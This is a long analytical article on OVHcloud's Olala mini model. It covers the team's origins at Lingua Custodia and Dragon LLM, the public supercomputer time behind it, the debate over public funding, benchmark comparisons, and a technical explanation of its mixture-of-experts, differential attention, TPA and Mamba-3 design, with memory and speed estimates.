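Klaba would presumably answer that newcomers in his "second wave" can skip much of the exploring that OpenAI and Anthropic paid for. This is partly true, as Arcee could hardly have built Trinity Large for 20 million dollars without other people's findings. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* is sceptical about how far copying can go. MiniMax and Z.ai can copy too, yet they still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Rich laboratories can also copy from poor ones, especially if the poor ones publish their models, as OVHcloud does. A startup that hires a researcher from OpenAI may also lose one to it.

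Falling costs also help OVHcloud's competitors. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, abilities that appear in the most advanced models are likely to be widely available in less than a year, in open models that run on a personal computer. A developer that spends a year and 150 million euros matching today's best models may find that customers can already download something as good for free. Klaba's estimate is plausible for matching today's frontier models, but the the frontier keeps advancing while OVHcloud builds its own.

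Many companies do not need a large model. Olivier Debeugny, who runs OVHcloud's model laboratory, said in Monde Numérique's *Comment OVHcloud veut s'imposer en IA avec Olala* (2026) that some customers have very specific needs, such as sorting documents, recognising identity papers when a bank checks a new client, or interpreting payment messages between banks. Others cannot let their data leave their own machines, which may have limited computing power. Debeugny said the team had focused on frugality from the beginning because it had always worked with little money. Small models for such customers would cost far less than 150 million euros to develop, but developing them is a more limited project than the one Klaba described in June.

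## Where the team and the computing power came from

The team behind Olala mini started out at Lingua Custodia, a Paris company that developed language software for the financial sector. In 2024 Lingua Custodia won a European Commission contest for developers of large AI models. The prize included a large amount of time on a public supercomputer, so the EU helped pay for the team's first big training runs. The company later renamed itself Dragon LLM, and OVHcloud bought it in March 2026.

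### The Grand Challenge

The contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge, opened in November 2023. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, an EU-funded project called AI-BOOST ran it with the Commission and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its partner countries buy and run supercomputers. Applicants had to propose language models that would beat the best existing systems at some relevant tasks.

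AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge* was open only to small and medium-sized companies in the EU, so universities, research centres and large companies were among those excluded. Each winner could receive up to 250,000 euros and 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI in Finland or Leonardo in Italy, and had 12 months to use the computing time. Even at a rental price of one euro per GPU-hour, the full computing award was worth eight times the full cash prize.

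The organisers received 94 proposals and chose four, according to LUMI. Lingua Custodia aimed to make AI systems for finance five times faster. The Commission granted the awards on 26 June 2024, ANSA (2024) reported. Winners had to either release their models under a licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, so a company could keep its model private if it published its findings.

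### The purchase

OVHcloud completed its purchase of all Dragon LLM's shares on 25 March 2026, the day it announced the agreement, according to its *Condensed Half-Year Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). OVHcloud did not disclose the price or the number of employees in the announcement or those accounts.

The prices of two other purchases in 2026 are public. OVHcloud paid 2.0 million euros for the encryption company Seald in January. It issued 1,807,186 new shares at 15.66 euros each to buy the voice-AI startup Gladia, according to the venture capital firm XAnge (2026). The shares total 28.3 million euros, and some carry warrants that can add to the price if Gladia meets its targets. Gladia cost about fourteen times as much as Seald, so the two prices are of little use for estimating what OVHcloud paid for Dragon LLM.

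In March, OVHcloud called its new colleagues "fine-tuning experts". They had already pre-trained their own model, Dragon-3B-Base-alpha. By November, OVHcloud was calling them an exceptional AI team and crediting the public programme with bringing them together. They now work under the name OVHai LLM, which also appears on the Hugging Face page for their old model.

### Time on a public supercomputer

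A company can rent a server from OVHcloud by the hour, but to get free time on a public supercomputer it usually has to apply with a description of its project. Reviewers choose among the applicants, and those who succeed get a set number of hours and a deadline. The company's engineers then send jobs to a queue, and scheduling software starts each job once enough chips are free. Jobs have a time limit, so engineers split a long training run into several jobs, each of which resumes from the last saved copy of the model.

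The team has used at least four such machines, according to Dragon LLM and OVHcloud.

| Machine | Country | Nvidia chips | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | Italy | A100 | Dragon-3B-Base-alpha |
| Jupiter | Germany | GH200 | Dragon-3B-Base-alpha and Olala mini |
| MeluXina | Luxembourg | A100 | Olala mini |
| Jean Zay | France | H100 | Olala mini |

Jean Zay is a French national machine, and the other three belong to the EuroHPC network. Jupiter was among the world's ten fastest supercomputers in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

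The Grand Challenge cannot have supplied the computing time for Olala mini, since the prize covered only LUMI and Leonardo and ran out in mid-2025. OVHcloud did not say in its announcement which programmes granted the later hours, how many hours they granted, or how the team divided its work among the three machines. The team probably won at least some of the time while it was still a small independent company. Dragon LLM had worked on Jupiter before the sale, and OVHcloud had owned the team for only twelve weeks when Klaba said in June that a model had finished pre-training there.

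OVHcloud published no hourly price for its 7 million euros of computing time. At the rental price assumed earlier, 2 to 3 euros per chip per hour, the sum would buy 2.3 to 3.5 million GPU-hours, somewhat more than a Grand Challenge prize. OVHcloud called the support "decisive".

That is easy to believe of a startup with little money, but harder to believe of OVHcloud, whose capital spending in the financial year to August 2026 was 372.9 million euros, according to the results that Begeek carried. The seven million euros of computing is less than 2 per cent of that. But OVHcloud's net profit that year was only 9.4 million euros, according to BFM Bourse's *Ovhcloud : OVH améliore sa rentabilité sur son exercice 2026*, and the computing would have used up much of it if the company had booked it all as a cost. OVHcloud could have paid, but a cautious board might well have refused because the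 team had not yet produced anything for the company to sell.

### What the team had built before

Dragon-3B-Base-alpha is the best evidence of what the team could do before OVHcloud bought it. The Commission gives its size as 3.6 billion parameters, more than the 3 billion in its name. The model combines ordinary attention, which refers back to earlier tokens, with layers that keep a running summary of the text in a fixed amount of memory.

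The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and SmolLM3, from Hugging Face. Dragon LLM gave none of the models worked examples before the questions.

| Test | Task | Dragon | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science questions | 50.0 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science questions | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
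| HellaSwag | Choosing how an everyday scene continues | 71.7 | 54.5 | 75.2 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 65.0 | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 79.1 | 77.9 | 78.8 |
| SWDE | Finding facts in web pages | 89.9 | 92.0 | 88.0 |
| FDA | Finding facts in US regulatory documents | 81.1 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| Average of all seven | | 73.27 | 71.56 | 73.23 |
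| Average without HellaSwag | | 73.5 | 74.4 | 72.9 |

Qwen3-4B would match Dragon's full average if it scored 66.5 on HellaSwag. It scored 54.5, which looks odd because the two models are within 3 points of each other on the other common-sense and language tests.

A mix-up of measures could explain this. Dragon LLM used the testing program lm-eval, which reports two HellaSwag scores. One is the share of right answers, and the other corrects for the length of the possible endings, since a model tends to give long endings a low probability regardless of their content. For models of this size, the corrected score is often 15 to 20 points higher. If the table has the uncorrected score for Qwen3-4B and the corrected one for the other two, Dragon never had a lead, but the published table isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

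The comparison with SmolLM3 looks sounder. The two averages are practically equal, and Dragon scores 5 points higher on the FDA documents. That result matters more than the average, because a model that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary can easily lose a date or dosage needed later. Dragon's mixture of layers apparently kept such details better than SmolLM3 did, though not as well as Qwen3-4B.

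Dragon LLM's claim to have used three to five times less data is right for SmolLM3 but understates the difference for Qwen3-4B. Hugging Face reported about 11 trillion tokens for SmolLM3, which is 3.2 times Dragon's 3.5 trillion. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for the Qwen3 models, which is ten times Dragon's total.

The two models can't do all the same things, which makes the tenfold saving less remarkable. Alibaba's 36 trillion tokens cover 119 languages and dialects and include a great deal of mathematics and code, which the seven tests leave out. Dragon LLM warned that, without further fine-tuning, its model does badly at tasks that need specialist knowledge, numerical precision or structured reasoning, all of which a bank would want.

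The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* makes the stronger claim that Dragon achieves "leading-model quality" with a third of the computing power. That fraction is about right if the comparison is with SmolLM3. By the rule for training compute, Dragon took a little over a third as many operations. But SmolLM3 is a small model meant for modest hardware, and Dragon LLM did not compare its model with any of the large models most people would call leading.

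Dragon's scores show that a small team could pre-train a sound 3-billion-parameter model with unusually little data. Olala mini has a different design, so the scores are evidence of the team's ability, not of the new model's quality. Whether the same people can manage a model thirty times as large depends partly on where they find the chips.

### Whether public machines can carry a larger model

Jupiter is powerful enough to train the model of at least 100 billion parameters that OVHcloud wants. Arcee's Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train. If each of Jupiter's chips ran as fast as those used to train Luciole-1B, a run of that size would need 1.8 million GPU-hours. That would take about three days on all of Jupiter's roughly 24,000 chips, or five weeks on 2,048 of them.

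Getting permission is harder. The 1.8 million GPU-hours are 90 per cent of a Grand Challenge prize, which would leave only 10 per cent for experiments. The team also could not enter such a contest again under the 2023 rules, because it no longer counts as a small or medium-sized company. The EU's definition requires fewer than 250 employees, including those of a parent company, and OVHcloud has more than 3,000.

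EuroHPC has also held calls for computing time that were open to larger companies, normally for research whose results they agree to publish. OVHcloud's habit of releasing its models should help it qualify. More capacity is due in 2027 with Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale computer (one that performs at least 10¹⁸ operations per second). But OVHcloud would be competing for time with scientists and with startups that have no other source of computing power.

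The Commission has also backed another group to build a very large model. In February 2026 it opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. On 19 June, two days after Klaba's interview, it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) describes the planned model as open-source and covering all 24 official EU languages. OVHcloud would have to persuade public bodies to support a smaller model alongside EUROPA's.

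OVHcloud will probably have to pay for most of a large model itself. It has the electricity, with only 140 of its 250 megawatts of connected capacity in use, but money is tighter. Klaba's 150 to 200 million euros would be 40 to 54 per cent of a year's capital spending. At the end of February 2026, the company had 36 million euros in cash and net debt of 1.27 billion. It also had an unused bank credit line of 200 million euros, so it could borrow the whole sum, but this would add to a debt that already cost it 28.6 million euros in interest payments in half a year.

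### Should the public pay?

The argument for the support is strongest for the early years. In 2024 Lingua Custodia was a small company with an idea about efficient models, and a few million GPU-hours turned it into one of the few teams in Europe that can pre-train a model. The public also benefits, because startups across Europe can build on Olala mini without paying for it. OVHcloud is releasing the model under a licence that allows commercial use, which is more than the Grand Challenge required of its winners.

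OVHcloud's shareholders have also gained, and the case for supporting them with public money is less obvious. In the half-year to February 2025, the company spent 352.5 million euros buying back its own shares, fifty times the value of the computing behind Olala mini. Public computing time is also scarce. Ninety applicants to the Grand Challenge received nothing, and time on Jupiter that goes to a listed company is not available to universities or younger firms. The sale price of Dragon LLM is not public, so taxpayers cannot see how much of the value they helped create went to its former owners.

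Support for OVHcloud's research would not be unusual in France. The company received 5.1 million euros in research tax credits in the half-year to February 2026, and it has a loan of 200 million euros from the European Investment Bank, the EU's lender. In December 2026 the French state granted the cloud providers OVHcloud, Scaleway and Cloud Temple 75 million euros to strengthen the country's sovereign cloud (Boero, 2026, *OVHcloud, Scaleway et Cloud Temple décrochent 75 millions d'euros*).

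Unlike a tax credit or a loan, free computing time leaves a company with none of the cost. Giving it to Lingua Custodia was reasonable, because the company probably could not have trained its models otherwise. If OVHcloud applies for computing time to train a model of 100 billion parameters, the public body reviewing the application should ask whether the company would train it anyway. It would if Klaba meant what he told Reuters about OVHcloud's future depending on this technology.

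## How Olala mini works

A year before the launch, Debeugny told the trade magazine DirectIndustry (2025) that a model with 7 billion parameters, only 1 billion of them active, could run on a standard server without AI chips. Olala mini has those proportions. Its designers wanted a model that is cheap to run, and most of its unusual parts reduce either the arithmetic per token or the memory a long text takes up.

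The model has 36 layers. Of these, 29 use a component called Mamba-3 to bring in information from earlier tokens, and the other 7 use attention for this. *Olala (by OVH), a MoE that can run on CPU* (k33g_org, 2026) takes these counts from OVHcloud's model card, and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the same split. The number of experts that each token uses also comes from the blog by k33g_org, who admits to not being a specialist in model design. But OVHcloud itself gives the two kinds of layer and the 256 experts per layer.

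### The path of one token

1. The software looks the token up in a table and gets a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents the token.
2. In the first layer, the Mamba-3 or attention component adds information from earlier tokens to the vector.
3. A router scores 256 experts and picks 6. Those six and a shared expert, which works on every token, process the vector and add their results to it.
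4. The vector goes through steps 2 and 3 again in each of the other 35 layers.
5. A final calculation turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Information passes between tokens only in step 2, so this step determines how much memory a long text needs. The experts in step 3 contain most of the model's parameters.

### Mixture of experts

The router is simple: it multiplies the token's vector by a table of numbers and gets one score per expert. If x is the incoming vector, E₁ to E₂₅₆ are the experts and S is the shared expert, the usual formula for the output is:

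y = x + S(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the six experts with the highest scores

Here gᵢ(x) is a weight calculated from expert i's score, so experts with higher scores contribute more. Training adjusts the router along with the rest of the model, so nobody assigns subjects to the experts. There are about 369 billion ways to pick 6 experts out of 256, so even one layer can process different tokens very differently.

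The published sizes are enough to estimate how big an expert is. Let p be the number of parameters in each of the 256 experts, and c the number in the rest of the model, including the shared experts.

- All parameters: c + 36 × 256 × p = 7 billion
- Active parameters: c + 36 × 6 × p = 1 billion

Subtracting one line from the other gives 9,000 × p = 6 billion, so an expert has about 670,000 parameters and everything else has about 860 million. These figures are rough because OVHcloud rounds both sizes. The 216 experts used for each token hold only about 140 million parameters, a seventh of the active total, so most of the work on a token happens in parts of the model that process every token.

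The computer has to keep all 7 billion parameters available, because each token may need different experts from the last. OVHcloud's announcement is confusing on this point. It attributes the model's modest memory needs to each request using only a fraction of the model, but that fraction applies to each token. If the router picked experts at random, which real routers do not, 100 tokens would be enough to use 91 per cent of the experts in a layer. The announcement also describes "one billion active parameters spread across 256 experts per layer", although 250 of those experts are inactive for any given token. The design does make generation faster, because the chip reads fewer parameters per token.

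### Ordinary attention

An attention component calculates three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The key works like a label on an earlier token, the query like a search term, and the value is the information that the search returns. For the current token's query q, and the key kₛ and value vₛ of each token s in the text so far:

- weight of token s: aₛ = softmax(q · kₛ / √d)
- output: Σ aₛ vₛ

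The dot product q · kₛ is large when the query and the key match, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Models run several of these searches, called heads, in parallel in each layer.

The software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. The cache grows with every token, but the number of comparisons grows faster because each token has to be compared with all earlier ones. A text of 32,000 tokens takes about 512 million comparisons per head in each layer, and a text twice as long takes four times as many.

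Olala mini's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, is currently 32,000. OVHcloud plans to extend it to 128,000 in version 1.1, so the computing resources that long texts require are important to the design.

### Subtracting the noise

OVHcloud's attention component, Differential-TPA, combines two published ideas. "Differential" refers to a method from *Differential Transformer* (2024) that addresses a weakness of softmax. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so in a text of 32,000 tokens, irrelevant tokens with a weight of 0.00001 each would together receive almost a third of the total.

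Differential attention calculates two sets of weights, or attention maps, from separate queries and keys, and subtracts one from the other:

output = (softmax(Q₁K₁ᵀ / √d) − λ softmax(Q₂K₂ᵀ / √d)) V

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and λ is a number learned in training. The weight that both maps give to irrelevant tokens largely cancels out, much as noise-cancelling headphones subtract a sound they pick up separately. In this invented example, the model needs to find the amount on an invoice, and λ is 0.5.

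| Token | Main map | Subtracted map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| total | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 4,200 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| Tuesday | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The subtraction raises the right token's share of the total weight from 55 to 85 per cent. It also reduces the total weight to 0.5, so the model rescales the output.

*Differential Transformer* reports experiments in which differential attention helped models retrieve key information and reduced hallucinations (statements a model makes up). The method also produced fewer extreme values inside the model, which should make it easier to do the arithmetic with fewer bits. Those experiments used differential attention throughout the model, but Olala mini uses it in only 7 layers, so the benefit may not be the same. The team had some practice with the method because Dragon LLM had already used it in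 its 3-billion-parameter model.

### Storing keys and values as small factors

TPA stands for tensor product attention, from *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025). It makes the cache smaller by storing the factors used to compute the keys and values instead of the full vectors.

Suppose that a layer has 16 heads and that each key has 128 numbers. One token's keys then form a table with 16 rows and 128 columns, or 2,048 numbers. TPA builds this table from a few pairs of short vectors:

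K = (1/R) × (a₁ ⊗ b₁ + … + a_R ⊗ b_R)

Each a has 16 numbers, one per head, and each b has 128. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in a by every number in b, which gives a table of 2,048 numbers. With R = 2, the software stores 2 × (16 + 128) = 288 numbers instead of 2,048. Values work the same way, so each token needs 576 numbers per layer, 86 per cent fewer than the 4,096 in ordinary attention.

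This makes the keys less flexible. With two pairs, the keys of all 16 heads have to be mixtures of the same two b vectors, while ordinary attention lets every head have its own key. The restriction is milder than it sounds, because the model calculates new factors for every token and learns to work within the limit from the start of training. A higher R loosens the restriction but takes more memory. OVHcloud's announcement does not give the value of R or explain how the company combined the two methods. Presumably the model builds the keys for both attention maps out of small factors.

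### The running summary in the other 29 layers

A state-space layer such as Mamba-3 has no growing cache. It keeps a fixed set of numbers, the state, and updates it at each token. In Mamba-2, the previous version, the update is:

- new state: hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + γₜ Bₜ xₜ
- output: yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

Here xₜ is the input from the current token, Bₜ controls where in the state that input goes, and Cₜ controls which parts of the state the layer reads out. The factor αₜ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old state that the layer keeps. If αₜ stays at 0.99, 37 per cent of a token's contribution is left after 100 more tokens, and if it stays at 0.9, practically nothing is left.

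The model recalculates these quantities from each token, so it can clear much of the state when a new topic starts and preserve it through filler words. γₜ equals a single number, the step size Δₜ, and αₜ is e raised to the product of Δₜ and a negative number. A larger step therefore erases more of the past and gives more weight to the current token.

Mamba-3 changes this update in three ways, which Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, derive from the theory of continuous signals. In that theory the input changes smoothly over time, and a program that sees it only at separate moments has to estimate what happened in between. Mamba-2 assumes that the newest value applied for the whole interval. Mamba-3 uses a weighted average of the values at both ends:

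hₜ = αₜ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − wₜ) Δₜ αₜ Bₜ₋₁ xₜ₋₁ + wₜ Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

The model calculates the weight wₜ, between 0 and 1, from the current token. If wₜ is 1, the formula is the same as Mamba-2's. Otherwise, each update combines two neighbouring tokens. Earlier versions needed a separate component, called a short convolution, to do this.

By itself, the change lowered the perplexity of a 440-million-parameter model only slightly, from 16.68 to 16.49. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. Adding adjustable constants to B and C brought it down to 15.72. With both changes in place, restoring the short convolution raised it slightly to 15.85.

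#### Rotation

Mamba-2 can only shrink its state from one token to the next, so it can't do some very simple calculations, such as checking whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. A layer can do this by turning an arrow half a circle at each 1 and leaving it alone at each 0. If the arrow ends up pointing backwards, the number is odd. Mamba-2 can't use this method because shrinking an arrow doesn't turn it around.

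Mamba-3 allows such rotations and calculates the angles from the tokens. Mathematically, this amounts to using complex numbers in the state. Lahoti and colleagues trained small models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. The results below are in per cent, adjusted for guessing.

| Task | Mamba-2 | Mamba-3 without rotation | Mamba-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of ones | 0.9 | 2.3 | 100.0 |
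| Modular arithmetic without brackets | 47.8 | 1.5 | 98.5 |
| Modular arithmetic with brackets | 0.9 | 0.7 | 87.8 |

In modular arithmetic, numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. *Mamba-3*'s introduction describes Mamba-2 as no better than guessing at arithmetic, but its score of 47.8 contradicts this. Still, rotation clearly adds an ability that was missing. It is less clear how much this matters in a business document. It might help a model track something that changes repeatedly, like the status of an order, but these tests do not cover that.

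#### More arithmetic in the same time

When a Mamba model generates text, the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. It performs about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves, while an Nvidia H100 could perform about 295. A variant of Mamba-3 uses some of this idle capacity by writing several inputs to each part of the state per token instead of one. The experiments used four. This requires up to four times as much arithmetic, but the chip still moves the state only once.

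In one measurement, a step took 0.179 milliseconds with this variant, 0.156 with standard Mamba-3 and 0.203 with Mamba-2. Training slows down more, to about half the speed with four inputs. OVHcloud did not say in its announcement which variant Olala mini uses.

Lahoti and colleagues compared whole designs by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. The Transformer, which uses attention in every layer, averaged 55.4 per cent over seven tests of language and common sense. Mamba-2 averaged 55.7, standard Mamba-3 56.4 and the Mamba-3 variant with several inputs 57.6. Mamba-3 also reached about the same perplexity as Mamba-2 while using a state half as large.

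Gated DeltaNet, the state-updating layer in the team's earlier Dragon model, scored 55.8, so OVHcloud had a modest reason to switch to Mamba-3. According to Tech Jack Solutions, Nvidia has already reported better results than Mamba-3 from Gated DeltaNet-2, the successor to Gated DeltaNet, in models with 1.3 billion parameters. Because these leads are small and short-lived, OVHcloud may well replace the layer again in a later model.

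### The memory Olala mini needs

Running the model takes memory for its parameters and for a cache of the text it is working on. The hybrid design reduces the cache because only 7 of the 36 layers use attention. If all heads are the same size, the cache is 7/36, or 19 per cent, of what it would be with attention in every layer. TPA shrinks it further.

The table uses the dimensions assumed above (16 heads with 128 numbers each, and R = 2), with each number stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Olala mini's real dimensions may differ, which would change the gigabyte figures but not the 19 per cent.

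| Design | Cached numbers per token | Cache at 32,000 tokens | Cache at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention in 36 layers | 147,456 | 9.4 GB | 37.7 GB |
| Ordinary attention in 7 layers | 28,672 | 1.8 GB | 7.3 GB |
| TPA in 7 layers | 4,032 | 0.26 GB | 1.0 GB |

The 29 Mamba-3 layers add a little to the two lower rows. If each layer's state holds about 524,000 numbers, a plausible size for a model like this, together they take up 30 megabytes, however long the text is. Each state takes as much memory as the cache of one ordinary attention layer after 128 tokens.

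The saving would be smaller against a typical competitor than against the top row, because in many current models, several heads share the same keys and values. With four sets of keys and values per layer instead of 16, the cache in the top row would be 2.4 GB at 32,000 tokens. TPA in 7 layers would still need a ninth of that.

For a cloud company, the smaller cache matters most when many customers use the model at once, because they can share one copy of the parameters but each needs a separate cache. On a chip with 80 GB of memory, a 16-bit copy of Olala mini leaves 66 GB free. That would hold the caches of six users with 32,000 tokens each if the model used ordinary attention throughout, or more than 200 with the design in the bottom row, although the chip might not be fast enough to serve them all. Debeugny claims in DirectIndustry that a model on the Dragon architecture can handle far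 more users on the same machine, and these figures make that believable.

#### Fitting the parameters on an 8 GB card

The parameters are a bigger obstacle on a small machine. OVHcloud gives the model's format as BF16, which uses 2 bytes per parameter, so the 7 billion parameters fill 14 GB. In the same passage, OVHcloud advertises that the model runs on a graphics card with 8 GB. This is possible only if the user runs a compressed copy, or keeps some of the experts in the computer's main memory and accepts a slower model.

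This compression is called quantisation. The software divides the parameters into small groups, stores one scale for each group, and rounds every parameter to one of a few levels on that scale. Five bits allow 32 levels. The rounding introduces small errors throughout the model, which usually reduce its quality somewhat.

The smallest file that k33g_org found is 6 GB, or nearly 7 bits per parameter. Its name indicates a 5-bit format, so it presumably keeps some parts at higher precision. On an 8 GB card, it leaves 2 GB. The cache in the bottom row of the table would fit in that space even at 128,000 tokens, while the cache for ordinary attention in all 36 layers would not fit even at 32,000. So the 8 GB claim depends on quantisation to shrink the parameters and, if the user wants the full context window, on the hybrid design to shrink the cache.

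OVHcloud measured its headline speed of 160 tokens per second on different hardware, an RTX A4500 graphics card with 20 GB of memory, which is enough to hold the uncompressed model.

### Evidence that hybrids help

A smaller cache would not be worthwhile if it made the model worse. To test whether it does, researchers have to train two models that are as similar as possible except in design, which is expensive at a realistic size.

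The Allen Institute's Olmo Hybrid is the most useful such comparison for judging Olala mini. The institute started from its own Olmo 3 7B, in which three of every four layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent few thousand tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and keeps full attention in every fourth layer. With this change, Skila AI reported, the model needed 49 per cent fewer training tokens to match Olmo 3's score on the knowledge test MMLU.

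This is good evidence that a model of this size can drop attention from most of its layers without losing knowledge, and perhaps learn faster. It applies only partly to Olala mini, because Olmo Hybrid uses all of its 7 billion parameters for every token and has no Mamba-3 layers. The two recipes were also largely the same but not identical, so some of the saving could come from other changes. Olmo 3 already restricted most of its attention to a window, so the experiment does not show how a hybrid compares with a model that uses full attention in every layer.

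Lahoti and colleagues tested that at a smaller scale, using Mamba-3 itself. They trained hybrids with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers, close to Olala mini's ratio of about one to four. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives their scores, in per cent, on tests of finding information in a text. In the last two rows, the model has to retrieve a fact hidden in a long irrelevant passage.

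| Test | Transformer | Mamba-3 alone | Hybrid | Hybrid with extra normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWDE, facts in web pages | 48.9 | 28.5 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| FDA, facts in regulatory documents | 58.4 | 23.4 | 65.9 | 52.4 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 46.6 | 40.1 | 47.0 | 47.3 |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | 67.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.7 |
| Hidden fact, 2,048 tokens | 100.0 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
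| Hidden fact, 4,096 tokens | 0.0 | 50.6 | 9.4 | 96.0 |

Mamba-3 alone is much worse than the Transformer at pulling facts out of documents. Adding a few attention layers produces a hybrid that beats the Transformer on web pages and regulatory documents, does about as well on SQuAD, and does slightly worse on trivia.

The Transformer's score of zero at 4,096 tokens is not a fair measure of attention, because the text is twice as long as any in its training and its method of encoding token positions probably fails beyond the trained length. The hybrids' attention layers do not encode positions.

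The last column shows how sensitive these models are to details. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a layer to keep them in a steady range. Adding one more normalisation step raised the hybrid's score on the longer hidden-fact test from 9.4 to 96.0, but lowered its score on the FDA documents by 13.5 points. The *Mamba-3* paper calls the loss on real-world tasks slight, which is true of the average but not of this test. A hybrid with the older Mamba-2 scored 71.0 on the FDA documents, higher than either version with Mamba-3, so the newest layer does not always give a hybrid the best result.

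### Where the design can fail

The model's most likely weakness is exact recall from a long text. At 32,000 tokens, an ordinary attention layer with the dimensions assumed above would hold 250 times as many numbers as a Mamba-3 state. If a user pastes in a contract and only then asks for the notice period in clause 14, the 29 Mamba-3 layers may have kept nothing about it. The seven attention layers can still retrieve the clause, but they must use keys and values built from a few small factors.

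Putting the question before the document should help, because the Mamba-3 layers can then keep the information relevant to the question. A bank that wants to extract figures from long filings would benefit from testing both orders on its own documents.

The model may also do poorly on texts longer than those it was trained on. The plain hybrid found the hidden fact every time in texts of 2,048 tokens, but less than one time in ten at 4,096. A window of 128,000 tokens needs a manageable amount of memory, as the table of cache sizes shows, but OVHcloud will have to train and test version 1.1 on texts of that length before customers can rely on it.

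Long tasks may expose problems that short tests miss. The Chinese developer MiniMax used linear attention, a relative of Mamba that has a fixed-size memory and needs less computation than regular attention, but returned to regular attention for its M2 model. According to Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, linear attention had worked well on ordinary prompts but did poorly in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. OVHcloud presents Olala mini as a model for agents, which reason over many steps and need to recall earlier results exactly.

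## What tests and use show about Olala mini

Most published figures on Olala mini's performance are about speed and cost, and most come from OVHcloud. The table lists the main figures from November 2026 and the conditions given for each.

| Measurement | Result | Reported by | Conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on a graphics card | 160 tokens per second | OVHcloud | Nvidia RTX A4500 |
| Speed without a graphics card | 50 tokens per second | OVHcloud | "A standard processor" |
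| Response time at the search engine Qwant | 20% shorter | OVHcloud | Compared with an unnamed earlier model |
| Running cost at Qwant | One third | OVHcloud | Compared with the same unnamed model |
| Quality at Qwant | Equivalent | Debeugny, head of the laboratory | None |
| Use without a graphics card | Works, but waits can feel very long | The developer k33g_org | 6 GB file, virtual machine on a Mac |

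### Speed

OVHcloud does not give the prompt length, the number of simultaneous users or the numerical format behind its two speed figures. As Aubard notes in *Qwant utilise déjà Olala mini. Que change l'IA française d'OVHcloud ?* (2026), the processor figure comes from OVHcloud itself and depends on the configuration. Cloud Mercato's *OVHcloud GPU benchmark*, a speed test of Meta's Llama 3 models on OVHcloud's graphics processors, gives the kind of detail that OVHcloud leaves out. It includes the command used, which sends one request at a time with a context of 2,048 tokens and at most 128 tokens of output, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat the test.

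OVHcloud's speed figures can still be checked against the hardware's limits. The main limit is usually how fast the chip can read the active parameters from memory. In 16-bit format, Olala mini's 1 billion active parameters take up 2 GB. The RTX A4500 can read 640 GB per second, so it could generate at most 320 tokens per second for one user. OVHcloud reports half that, which is believable for software that handles a new design.

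Generating 50 tokens per second on a processor, at 2 GB per token, means reading 100 GB from memory per second. A good desktop computer with two memory channels reaches about 90, so OVHcloud probably used either a server processor, which has more channels, or a compressed copy of the model. With the 6 GB file that k33g_org ran, each token would need about 0.86 GB, so the same speed would require 43 GB per second, which many recent desktops can manage.

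Both speeds are faster than people read. An answer of 400 tokens, roughly 300 English words, would take 8 seconds on the processor and 2.5 on the card. If the model first wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer would take 48 seconds on the processor and 15 on the card.

OVHcloud's figures also presumably cover only the speed at which the model writes. Before it can answer, the model has to process the prompt, and the processor's calculation speed limits this step. By the usual rule of two operations per active parameter per token, a prompt that fills the window of 32,000 tokens needs at least 6.4 × 10¹³ operations. At an assumed 500 billion useful operations per second, a processor would take about two minutes. A company that wants to summarise long contracts on ordinary office computers should time this step before it looks at tokens per second.

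### Running it outside OVHcloud

k33g_org's trial is a useful outside check on OVHcloud's claims, run on a personal Mac two days after the launch. OVHcloud's model card says that the model runs on a laptop with 6 to 14 GB of memory, including a PC without a graphics processor. k33g_org successfully ran the smallest file in a sandbox that could not reach the Mac's graphics processor, which confirms that the model can run without one.

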